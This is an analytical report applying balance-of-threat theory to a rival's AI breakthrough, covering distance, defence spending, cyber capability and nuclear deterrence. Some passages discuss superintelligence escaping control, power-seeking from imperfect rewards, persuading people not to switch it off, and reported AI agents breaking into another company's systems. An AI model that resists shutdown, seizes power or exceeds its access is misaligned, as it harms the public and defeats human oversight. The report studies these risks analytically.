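# Who Is Threatened by a Rival's AI Breakthrough? Balance-of-Threat Theory When Distance Gives No Protection

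## Balance-of-threat theory and the place of distance in it

Balance-of-threat theory explains how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American scholar of international relations, set it out in a 1985 article and a 1987 book. His central claim is that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which is often not the strongest one. He identifies four sources of threat: a state's total power, its nearness, its ability to attack, and how aggressive others believe its intentions are.

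Artificial intelligence complicates the second of these factors, geographic proximity. Armies and fleets lose strength over distance, but software may not, and neither may the economic power of whoever owns the best software. If one state pulled far ahead in AI, a distant government might be no safer than a neighboring one, and it is unclear whether either would sacrifice much to resist. Much of the dispute over which states would have reason to worry is about why proximity matters in Walt's theory.

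### Why threat differs from power

Walt was correcting balance-of-power theory, which holds that states ally against the strongest state. Its best-known modern version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). American officials in the Cold War tended to believe the reverse, that states side with a strong power and abandon a weak one. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt cites a 1953 National Security Council paper, which warned that allies who doubted American resolve would be tempted into neutrality, and Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, who feared that peace would collapse if America's pledge proved worthless.

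Scholars still call the two kinds of behaviour balancing and bandwagoning. Balancing means opposing a threatening state, by allying with others or by building up one's own strength. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or threatening state, for safety or for gain. Walt's definitions cover only the choice of allies. The wider sense of balancing, which includes a state's own armament, is more useful for states with no ally to turn to.

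If states responded to power alone, the great coalitions of the twentieth century should have been smaller. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) gives figures for three of them. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. The share opposing Germany rose to 51.7% after Russia left the war and the United States entered. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe sought American protection from the Soviet Union. Walt explains the German case by arguing that Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its size alone would have, and that its enemies knew this.

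The theory therefore identifies four sources of threat. Aggregate power is a state's total resources in population, industry, armed forces and technology. Geographic proximity is how near the state is. Offensive power is its capacity to threaten another state's sovereignty or territory while keeping its own losses acceptable, so an armoured force adds more to it than a line of border forts. The fourth source, perceived intentions, explains how a very strong state can go unopposed. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote in his memoirs that Britain had no objection in principle to one group of states predominating in Europe as long as that group promoted peace, and looked for counterweights only when it turned aggressive.

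Walt does not rank the four sources of threat. He says in the book that nobody can know in advance which will matter most in a given case, only that all of them are likely to matter. In the 1988 article, he concedes that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replies that a balance of power is too. That reply is fair, but an analyst who already knows how an alliance turned out can still choose among four unweighted causes, and one of them will usually fit. The theory is more convincing when only one source changes.

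### When states balance and when they bandwagon

Walt expects states to balance against a threatening state much more often than they join it, and in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) he gives two reasons. First, a state that lets a would-be hegemon grow too strong risks its own survival, since joining the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Second, a newcomer has more influence in the weaker camp, where its partners need it more. His 1987 book tests the claim on alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and finds that balancing was far more common.

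There are exceptions, mostly among weak states. A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition and may be the first to suffer for joining it, so it has more reason to give way. A state also has more reason to give way if it can find no ally, or if a war is nearly over and it wants to be on the winning side. Romania and Bulgaria, both partners of Germany, changed sides in 1944 as the Soviet army arrived. Walt also expects that when attack seems to have the advantage over defence, great powers will balance harder, weak states will bandwagon more often, and few states will stay neutral. This account treats bandwagoning as a kind of surrender, but Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) presents it as more often a bid for gain.

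The 1988 article applies the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and best illustrates the effect of proximity. At the end of the Second World War, Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the British and Americans had left, alongside breakaway Azerbaijani and Kurdish republics. Ahmad Qavam, the prime minister, first tried conciliation. He went to Moscow, agreed to an oil concession and took three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. When this brought him nothing, he dismissed the Tudeh ministers in October 1946 and went on to restore his government's authority in Azerbaijan. He could count on little American help. Washington had told its ambassador at the start of that month that Iran's independence was primarily Iran's own responsibility, and it announced a modest sale of military equipment only after the break. Walt reports in his notes that several historians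 credit the ambassador's private urging, so American influence may partly explain Qavam's decision, but Iran resisted its powerful neighbour without a guarantee from any other country.

Turkey's story is similar. In 1946 it refused a Soviet proposal for joint control of the Turkish Straits and insisted that it would fight alone if it had to. It then pressed for NATO membership until Britain and France dropped their objections. India was non-aligned, joining neither camp and dealing with both. After a border war with China in 1962, it turned to both superpowers for arms, getting $92 million worth from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964. For Pakistan the danger was always India. Pakistan's president, Mohammed Ayub Khan, wrote that Indian hostility was "the crux of the problem from the very beginning", and the country took help against India first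 from the United States and then from China.

None of the four was arming chiefly against the United States, the strongest state in the world. Three of them sought American protection, which was safe to rely on because the United States was far away. The Shah of Iran gave this reason during the Second World War, when he told American officials that their country was an especially valuable ally because it was "completely disinterested, having no contiguous frontiers" with his own.

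Iran after the 1979 revolution fits less well. Ayatollah Khomeini's government broke with the distant United States even though the Soviet Union lay across the border. Walt attributes this to ideology and domestic politics, and in 1988 he expected Soviet proximity to eventually bring Tehran back to at least amicable terms with Washington. It did not, but this is not a fair test of his forecast, which relied on a Soviet neighbour that ceased to exist in 1991. Still, the episode shows that intentions, real or imagined, can outweigh distance.

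### Why nearness is on the list

Walt includes nearness mainly because the ability to project power declines with distance. A state will therefore worry more about a middling power on its border than about a greater one overseas. A second reason, unrelated to projecting power, is that neighbours have more to quarrel about, beginning with the border itself. Kautilya, the ancient Indian theorist of statecraft, advised kings to treat their neighbours as enemies and their neighbours' neighbours as friends, and Pakistan's friendship with China closely fits this pattern.

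McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, also argues that water especially stops even the strongest states from imposing their will overseas, and that land neighbours are the most likely to fight. He writes for Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, which his argument supports. A companion paper, Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* study of the balance of power, says that the United States, China and Russia are each strongest in their own region and have some capacity to act outside it, while second-tier states can barely act beyond theirs. An article in 19FortyFive, a defence and foreign-affairs site, argues that distance would weaken states even if moving forces cost nothing. Resolve would still decline, because people care less about what is far away, and states would still know less about the place and the enemy. Historians of alliances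 disagree about whether distant sea powers provoke balancing at all.

Nearness makes a great power more threatening, but it does not always lead the power's neighbours to resist. A small state beside a great one may be so vulnerable that it accommodates its neighbour, and several such states together form a sphere of influence. Urho Kekkonen, Finland's president for a quarter of a century, explained his country's Cold War policy by saying that, as the ally of a distant great power, Finland would have had to stand permanent guard beside the Russian border, would have been the first to be overrun, and would have had no real say in the decision between war and peace. He was describing a frontline state, one close enough to a threatening power to be among the first attacked.

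### Boulding's gradient

Walt offers no formula for any of this. For the relation between power and distance he refers his readers to the economist Kenneth Boulding, whose *Conflict and Defense* (1962) is a general theory of conflict built largely with the tools of economics. (The same note in Walt's book points to a sceptic, Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in "Illusions of Distance" in 1968 that distance counted for less than people supposed.) Boulding treated states somewhat as an economist treats firms that sell over a territory and pay more to deliver the further they go. He called the rate at which a state's power falls with distance from its home base the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

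P(d) = P0 − c·d

Here P0 is the state's strength at home, d is the distance from home, c is the strength the state loses with each unit of distance, and P(d) is the strength it has left at distance d.

Suppose a small state has a strength of 50 on its own soil. A neighbour 200 kilometres away has a home strength of 60, and a much greater power 2,000 kilometres away has a home strength of 100. The table shows how much strength each of the other two can use against the small state as c falls.

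| Strength lost per km (c) | Neighbour (60 at home, 200 km away) | Distant power (100 at home, 2,000 km away) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 56 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 80 |
| 0 | 60 | 100 |

In the first row, the neighbour can overcome the small state and the distant power cannot. This was the Shah's situation, in which the stronger state makes the better friend. In the second row, the distant power has become more dangerous than the neighbour, although no state has moved or grown stronger at home. In the last row, geography no longer matters, and the stronger a state is, the more dangerous it is.

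Equivalently, an attacker prevails over a defender with home strength H only if P0 − H is greater than c·d. A weak state can therefore withstand a large gap in strength if c·d is large, but when c·d is zero, any gap is enough for the attacker to prevail.

In practice, power declines faster across a strait or a mountain range than along a railway, so the gradient is not a straight line. A forward base also shortens the distance over which a state must project force, which is part of the purpose of American garrisons in Germany and South Korea. The formula fully covers only two of Walt's four sources of threat, aggregate power (P0) and nearness (c·d). It includes offensive power only to the extent that some forces travel better than others, and it omits intentions, although a state able to arrive with overwhelming strength may have no wish to do so.

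### Who pays for defence

If nearness matters, then among allies with the same treaty and the same notional enemy, those closer to that enemy should spend more on defence. *Geography, Military Balance, and the Defence of NATO's Borderlands* (Motin, 2020) lists Norway and the three Baltic republics among the states most directly exposed to Russian military power. NATO's August 2025 estimates put Lithuania's defence spending for that year at 4.0% of GDP, Latvia's at 3.7%, and Estonia's and Norway's at 3.4% each. Poland, which borders both Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, led the alliance with about 4.5%. Spain, Portugal and Belgium, at the other end of the continent, each reported 2.0%, the minimum that members had promised.

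| Country | Position relative to Russia | Defence spending, 2025 estimate (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Borders Kaliningrad | 4.5 |
| Lithuania | Borders Kaliningrad | 4.0 |
| Latvia | Borders Russia | 3.7 |
| Estonia | Borders Russia | 3.4 |
| Norway | Borders Russia | 3.4 |
| Belgium | Western Europe | 2.0 |
| Portugal | Western Europe | 2.0 |
| Spain | Western Europe | 2.0 |

The pattern is strong, but distance alone cannot account for it. In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, Latvia and Lithuania spent a little under 1% of GDP on defence, and so did Spain. Their distance from Russia has not changed since, but the Baltic governments have changed their estimate of what Russia might do, and so have raised their defence spending far more than Spain has. Nearness seems to multiply the effect of perceived intentions. The cases of Hungary and Slovakia support this. Both countries border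 Ukraine, but their governments were on fairly easy terms with Moscow, and both spent close to the minimum in 2025. The United States, an ocean away, spent 3.2%, but it is paying for commitments on several continents.

Neighbours can also assess the threat from Russia differently. *So close and yet so far apart* (Banka) contrasts German leaders, who for years trusted trade to transform Europe for the better, with Baltic leaders, who continued to believe that military power was central to the region's affairs. Finland is the clearest case of a single state changing its assessment while its geography stayed the same. *From Soft Power to Hard Power* (Feldman, 2023) uses Walt's theory to trace Finnish strategy towards Russia from 1992 to 2022. Finland stayed outside NATO throughout, applied to join within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member in April 2023.

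Proximity still seems to matter when the threat is nuclear, even though a warhead does as much damage after a long flight as after a short one. South Korea, whose capital is some 50 kilometres from the border, has built its defence policy around North Korea's arsenal. European states that the North's longest-range missiles could probably also reach have not.

### What counts as an AI breakthrough, and whose

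Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China now build almost all of it. In this report, an AI breakthrough is an advance that puts one state's AI clearly ahead of all others, whether or not the lead is decisive. A decisive advantage is a lead great enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states and to keep that position. A state could lead for a year, sell its rivals nearly everything it makes, and never be able to dictate to anyone. People easily confuse a breakthrough with a decisive advantage, and much of the alarm about breakthroughs draws on fear of a decisive advantage.

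Exposure is how much security, income or autonomy a state stands to lose if another state achieves an AI breakthrough. It is broader than Walt's idea of threat, which mainly concerns security. A country in no danger of attack could still be badly exposed if its banks and ministries run on systems that a foreign government can switch off.

It also matters a great deal who gets there first. The leader may be a rival, as China would be for Japan. Walt built his theory for this case, in which the only question is how much of the rival's new strength can reach the exposed state. The leader may instead be a patron, a stronger state on which the exposed state relies for protection or essential technology, as Japan relies on the United States. A patron's breakthrough makes the client safer from third parties but more dependent on the patron's goodwill, which is the position Walt warned of when he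 wrote about trusting a dominant power to stay benevolent. The Shah's answer to that worry was that his patron did not border Iran, but this is a poor answer if the patron's power no longer weakens with distance. Finally, the leader may be neither a rival nor a patron, as China and the United States both are for Brazil, which trades heavily with both and has no territorial quarrel with either. Most states have that kind of relationship with at least one of the two.

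In Boulding's terms, an AI breakthrough would raise the leader's P0, perhaps by a great deal. Its effect on c and d is harder to determine. A cyberattack can reach Santiago about as easily as Seoul, which suggests that c is close to zero for that kind of power, but soldiers would still have to travel to occupy either city. Kilometres may also be the wrong unit for d. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that writers on strategy tend to leave distance out when they compare countries' power, and it raises the question of how distance should be measured. For AI, the measure might be how much a state depends on the leader's chips and models, or how far its government's alliances and goals differ from the leader's. Walt's theory therefore has to be tested against two possibilities, that c is near zero and that d has to measure something other than physical distance.

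## The view that a decisive AI advantage threatens every state

If AI power does not weaken with distance, Boulding's formula implies that the leader can overcome any weaker state, wherever it is. Several writers on AI accept this conclusion for the most extreme breakthrough, superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. In their view, every other state would be exposed to the leader, including its allies and countries that had stayed out of the contest.

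The case for this view combines two arguments. If the leading state controls its superintelligence, that state can use it to dominate everyone else. If nobody controls the superintelligence, it could harm everyone, whatever its makers intended.

### Domination by the state in control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. It cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison is relevant to the question of distance because the Spaniards had crossed an ocean.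 But it overstates the role of technology, since Cortés also had thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

According to the doctrine, once AI can do most AI research itself, progress will no longer depend on human researchers, and whoever reaches this point first will pull further ahead. The leader would then use its AI to design and produce weapons until it could disable any opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a post that introduces a longer study, treats access to AI as the single factor that would decide almost everything else between states.

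The same lead in time can give a state a much larger advantage when AI progress speeds up. Suppose one state remains six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research makes capability double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought a lead of months could be decisive. The calculation assumes that progress accelerates that much and that the follower cannot copy the leader's work. Analysts disagree about how fast followers catch up.

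*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, even if Washington meant it defensively.

Clients of the leading state are also at risk. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of joining one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war on the way. Even then, the client would have "absolutely no recourse" if the patron chose to violate its sovereignty. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that middle powers probably cannot catch up with the United States, and advises them to make sure in advance that an American superintelligence would refuse to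 crush them.

A state that is neither a rival nor a client of the leader is in much the same position, except that the leader owes it no gratitude. The leader's own citizens may not be safe either. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to give a state dominance abroad would also give whoever controls the AI unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive.

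### Harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls

In the argument from loss of control, the threat is the AI itself rather than a rival state. International relations theorists use "anarchy" to mean that no government stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it heads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that if the AI escapes its makers' control, it might become the "hierarch". They list this risk alongside defeat by a rival and the outbreak of war, which are both familiar from earlier arms races.

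Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could threaten people without hating them. They borrow the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only approximate what people want, and the systems often find unintended ways to earn them. A superintelligence could therefore end up with goals that no person chose, and it might pursue them by using resources that people need. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more power and a better chance of survival. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the neorealist argument that states seek power because nothing else guarantees their safety.

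To gauge how likely this is, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard that same year to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. As evidence that current systems knowingly break rules, they cite August 2026 reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The incident shows that a leading developer could not reliably confine its own agents, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an AI could overpower governments.

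The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply correctly removes a reason for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely.

Katzke and Futerman avoid this difficulty by taking no position on the likelihood. They argue only that people who believe in domination should also worry about loss of control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat the state that built it. And since only a very sudden leap in capability would produce a decisive advantage, the developer would have little time to make the AI safe. This is a strong argument against racing to superintelligence because it would be militarily decisive.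 One can avoid the conclusion only by believing that control will be easy even at great speed, and Amadori and colleagues identify this belief as what separates the dominance doctrine from the expectation of extinction.

The resulting danger threatens the leader as well as everyone else. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that an American superintelligence out of control would be no better for China than one under American control, because it could disempower both countries. A distant country with no part in the race would face the same danger.

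Bystanders could also suffer before anyone had won. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists major war as one of three possible outcomes of a race, alongside victory and loss of control. Such a war begins when a state that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would do this, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would be more plausible if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

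### Cyber capability and the alarm over Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence that AI power might cross distance comes from cyber operations. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at security work that the company gave only about fifty organisations access. According to ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, Mythos found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, ran models through a simulated multi-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first to complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. A simulation may be easier to attack than a well-defended ministry, but a model that can complete an intrusion matters a great deal because it reduces the need for skilled people.

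Governments and regulators far from California reacted within weeks. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national cyber-emergency team and the operator of the country's retail payment systems. She called the threat "unprecedented" and told banks to coordinate a real-time system for sharing intelligence about attacks. Singapore's Monetary Authority called in the chief executives of major banks. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume that it would always see new frontier models early. The European Central Bank convened risk officers from eurozone banks, and the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that making such models available to everyone without controls would be a "systemic risk".

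The reactions support the claim that distance gives little protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Financial authorities in the eurozone, Singapore and India all treated the same model as an urgent problem, even though their relationships with the United States differ. The United States is a patron to most of the eurozone through NATO, a close partner of Singapore, and neither patron nor rival to India.

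They give much less support to the larger claim about domination. None of these measures treated the United States as an adversary. The immediate worry was that someone would use a tool like Mythos against a bank, and the secondary worry was being shut out of it. A meeting of bankers also takes little effort, and in Walt's terms it is an attempt to reduce vulnerability rather than to balance against a threatening state. It is therefore weak evidence of what India or Singapore would sacrifice to prevent another country's AI breakthrough.

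Cyberattacks have limits too, even for a much better attacker. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that they have never disabled a whole society, although Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine. He adds that no AI can reliably reach a system that its owners have physically disconnected from outside networks. This limit helps armed forces, which can isolate their most important systems, more than banks or payment networks, which have to stay connected to operate.

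### New weapons and influence

The other ways AI power might reach distant states are more speculative. Amadori and colleagues list coordinated drone swarms, new biological weapons and missile defences among the capabilities expected by people who believe AI will bring domination. Drones and interceptors still need launch sites, fuel and factories, so distance would still matter unless the leader could produce them in enormous numbers. A pathogen needs no army to carry it and may spread beyond the intended victim's borders.

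An AI breakthrough could threaten every state even if no state became dominant. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon plays down the risk of conquest by a great power. He mainly fears that AGI would put weapons of mass destruction and large-scale subversion within the reach of individuals and small groups. All states would be exposed to that danger, to varying degrees depending on their defences and enemies, and it would make little difference which country had achieved the breakthrough.

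AI might also influence what people in other countries believe. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence could talk people out of switching it off. Persuading an engineer to leave a machine running is very different from persuading a government to surrender. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, accepts that superhuman persuasion would work well on an unaided person, but expects leaders with trustworthy AI advisers to resist it. Weisiger is more sceptical. He doubts that any message could convince soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks that suspicion of foreign AI propaganda would harden nationalist resistance. On either account, influence easily reaches distant countries but is least effective on the most important decisions, and a state without reliable AI of its own has more to fear.

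### What remains of Walt's four sources

If these arguments are right, a state's distance from the leader no longer affects how exposed it is. The leader's aggregate power and offensive power still matter, but they apply equally to every state. Its intentions also matter, but only as long as somebody controls the AI.

A simple model makes the last point more exact. Let q be the chance that the developer loses control of its superintelligence, with harm to everyone. Let m be the chance that, if it keeps control, it uses its power to subjugate a particular state. That state's total risk is then:

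q + (1 − q)·m

The developer's own risk is q. The table shows the results for an ally with an m of 0.2 and a rival with an m of 0.9. None of the values is an estimate.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Developer's risk | Ally's risk | Rival's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The rival faces far more risk than the ally when loss of control is fairly unlikely, but when it is likely, their risks are almost equal and even the developer is hardly better off than its rival. Distance is not part of the calculation. The term m covers everything Walt would call intentions, including any value a promise of restraint may have.

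The claim that every state is threatened is therefore true only if q or m is high for every state, including the leader's friends. Advocates of the domination argument tend to support a high m by pointing out that nobody could stop the leader. That shows what the leader could do, but Walt separates intentions from power because states have often tolerated a strong country they trusted.

A threat to every state would not necessarily lead every state to resist. A decisive advantage would favour attack over defence and leave threatened states without useful allies, which are two of Walt's conditions for bandwagoning. The Vassal's Wager is bandwagoning for these reasons. A government could fully accept that it was exposed and still decide that opposition would achieve nothing.

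Loss of control points to a different response, because the developer has as much reason as anyone to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy.

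*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a less hopeful model, in which a state that waits while its rival goes ahead loses the race without reducing the chance of catastrophe. A greater shared danger then gives it no reason to wait. The two conclusions are compatible, because holding back alone may be useless even if holding back together is best for everyone. Which case applies depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. A middle power shares the danger but can affect the outcome only by persuading or pressing the states that are racing.

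### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

All of this assumes that a decisive advantage is possible. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for one. The gain in military capability must be very rapid, since a gradual gain would give other states time to keep up or interfere. The leader must also be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the weaker state could still threaten nuclear retaliation that the leader would not be willing to risk.

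Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. National security specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that for as long as deterrence has existed, states have found it hard to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes what an attacker would have to do to remove that protection. It would have to prevent the defender from launching as soon as it detected the attack, find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. Failure at almost any of these would leave the attacker open to retaliation.

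A published summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, notes that if an attack destroyed 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5% could still do unacceptable damage. China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, so 5% would be about 30. Without a perfect missile defence, an attacker would have to destroy the entire arsenal to be safe. If it has the same independent chance of destroying each weapon, its chance of destroying all of them falls quickly as the arsenal grows.

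| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 600 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 55% |

Real weapons do not survive independently of one another, since sinking one submarine destroys many warheads at once, and a single failure in the attack could save many. But the table shows why a small arsenal protects a state much less than a large one, even if one surviving weapon is enough to destroy a city.

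Whether an attacker would accept these odds depends on what it stands to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the smallest prize, V, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike fully succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is what the attacker loses just by acting. If I is negligible, the prize has to be worth about 0.8 times the damage when π is 55%, but only about 0.05 times the damage when π is 95%. Few leaders would weigh the loss of their cities with such detachment. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) states the usual view that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. Still, the formula shows that deterrence weakens by degrees as π rises, and AI could raise π a good deal without making success certain.

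Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe ways AI could help a disarming nuclear strike succeed. AI-based intelligence could make submarines and missiles easier to find, and autonomous weapons could quickly destroy them or the command systems that control them. Even if AI didn't help such a strike succeed, it could make nuclear war more likely by shaping military decisions in a crisis.

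### The doubters and the replies to them

Fearon does not believe that AI would make a disarming strike reliable. The task is extremely complex, and nobody can rehearse it against a real opponent. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. AI may even help it hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports analyst Edward Geist's argument that AI could do more for military deception than for detection.

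Missile defence is also difficult. Interceptors in orbit have to be spread around the whole planet, because the state firing the missile chooses where to launch it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be reasonably sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Building such a system would take years, during which a rival could add warheads or sabotage the work. Torpedoes and stealth bombers would bypass it.

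Weisiger's doubts are broader. In war, he argues, capable opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's brilliant defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the German army encircled. An AI might find the best gamble available, but it could still fail. New weapons also provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger concludes that the first state to use AGI in war would gain less from going first than people suppose.

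Pimpale replies that a disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI let only the leader build interceptors for $100,000 each, the advantage would reverse. Pimpale expects AI to automate much of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make aerospace equipment expensive, and thinks it could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

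His own example requires the interceptor's price to fall by a factor of a hundred, from $10 million to $100,000. A factor of ten would only bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The example also assumes that each missile takes one interceptor to stop. If the attacker needed 1,600 in orbit to stop one missile, they would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. These figures come from different sources and may not describe comparable systems, but they suggest that cheaper engineering alone would not make missile defence cheaper than the missiles it stops. The leader might still prevail if its economy had grown large enough to pay for the defence anyway.

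Time may be a greater problem for the defender than cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020, the navy expects to receive it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. A state that replaces its deterrent on that schedule could find its submarines vulnerable long before it had anything better. This argument is a good reply to Fearon's list of countermeasures, many of which would have to be built in time. It applies less to cheap measures such as decoys and changes in how forces move.

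A leader might also not need to disarm its opponent. It could make a series of demands, none serious enough to justify nuclear war, while its economy and conventional forces grew. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks nuclear powers by how easily a leader could overcome them this way. The United States probably could not overcome China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to improve those weapons. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might gradually become irrelevant with its missiles intact. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome. The ranking is conjecture, but it gives a plausible reason why a country's exposure could depend as much on its AI industry as on its warheads.

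Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection from RAND and Perry World House, argues that a problem remains even if all the doubters are right, because states act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might cause a war by attacking or by putting its weapons on hair-trigger alert. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that frightened states might hand launch authority to more people or build systems that retaliate automatically. Such measures would protect the deterrent but make accidents more likely. Even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could therefore harm distant states through war and fallout.

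Perhaps the most useful historical evidence is from the years after 1945, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons but did not use them to conquer the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical, political and normative constraints, according to a summary of their interview. This is evidence against assuming a high m, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, whose owner might be able to impose its will without killing anyone and so have fewer scruples about doing it.

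### States without nuclear weapons

Most of this debate concerns a handful of countries. Nearly all states lack nuclear weapons, and Weisiger acknowledges that his point about nuclear retaliation does not apply to them. Forethought advises middle powers to maintain a second-strike capability as leverage, but among US allies only Britain and France have one. An AI lead far short of decisive could still threaten most states, because it would only need to defeat their ordinary defences.

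Weisiger thinks such a lead would affect some armed forces much more than others. Against an advanced opponent without AGI, the leader's gains would be real but limited, because the opponent would adapt and the leader would constantly have to replace lost drones and other equipment. Against an opponent that had not absorbed earlier military technology, the existing gap would widen further. He cites the Iraq War of 2003 as proof that such forces should already avoid a conventional war with an elite military.

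Defeating an army is also easier than governing a country. American forces had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the form of government that Washington wanted. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. A modest AI lead would not remove this difficulty, since persuasion and surveillance would have to work on a hostile population. Such a lead is more useful for coercion than for conquest. A leading state that wanted only a port or a favourable vote could threaten to disable a country's power grid or banks without occupying any territory.

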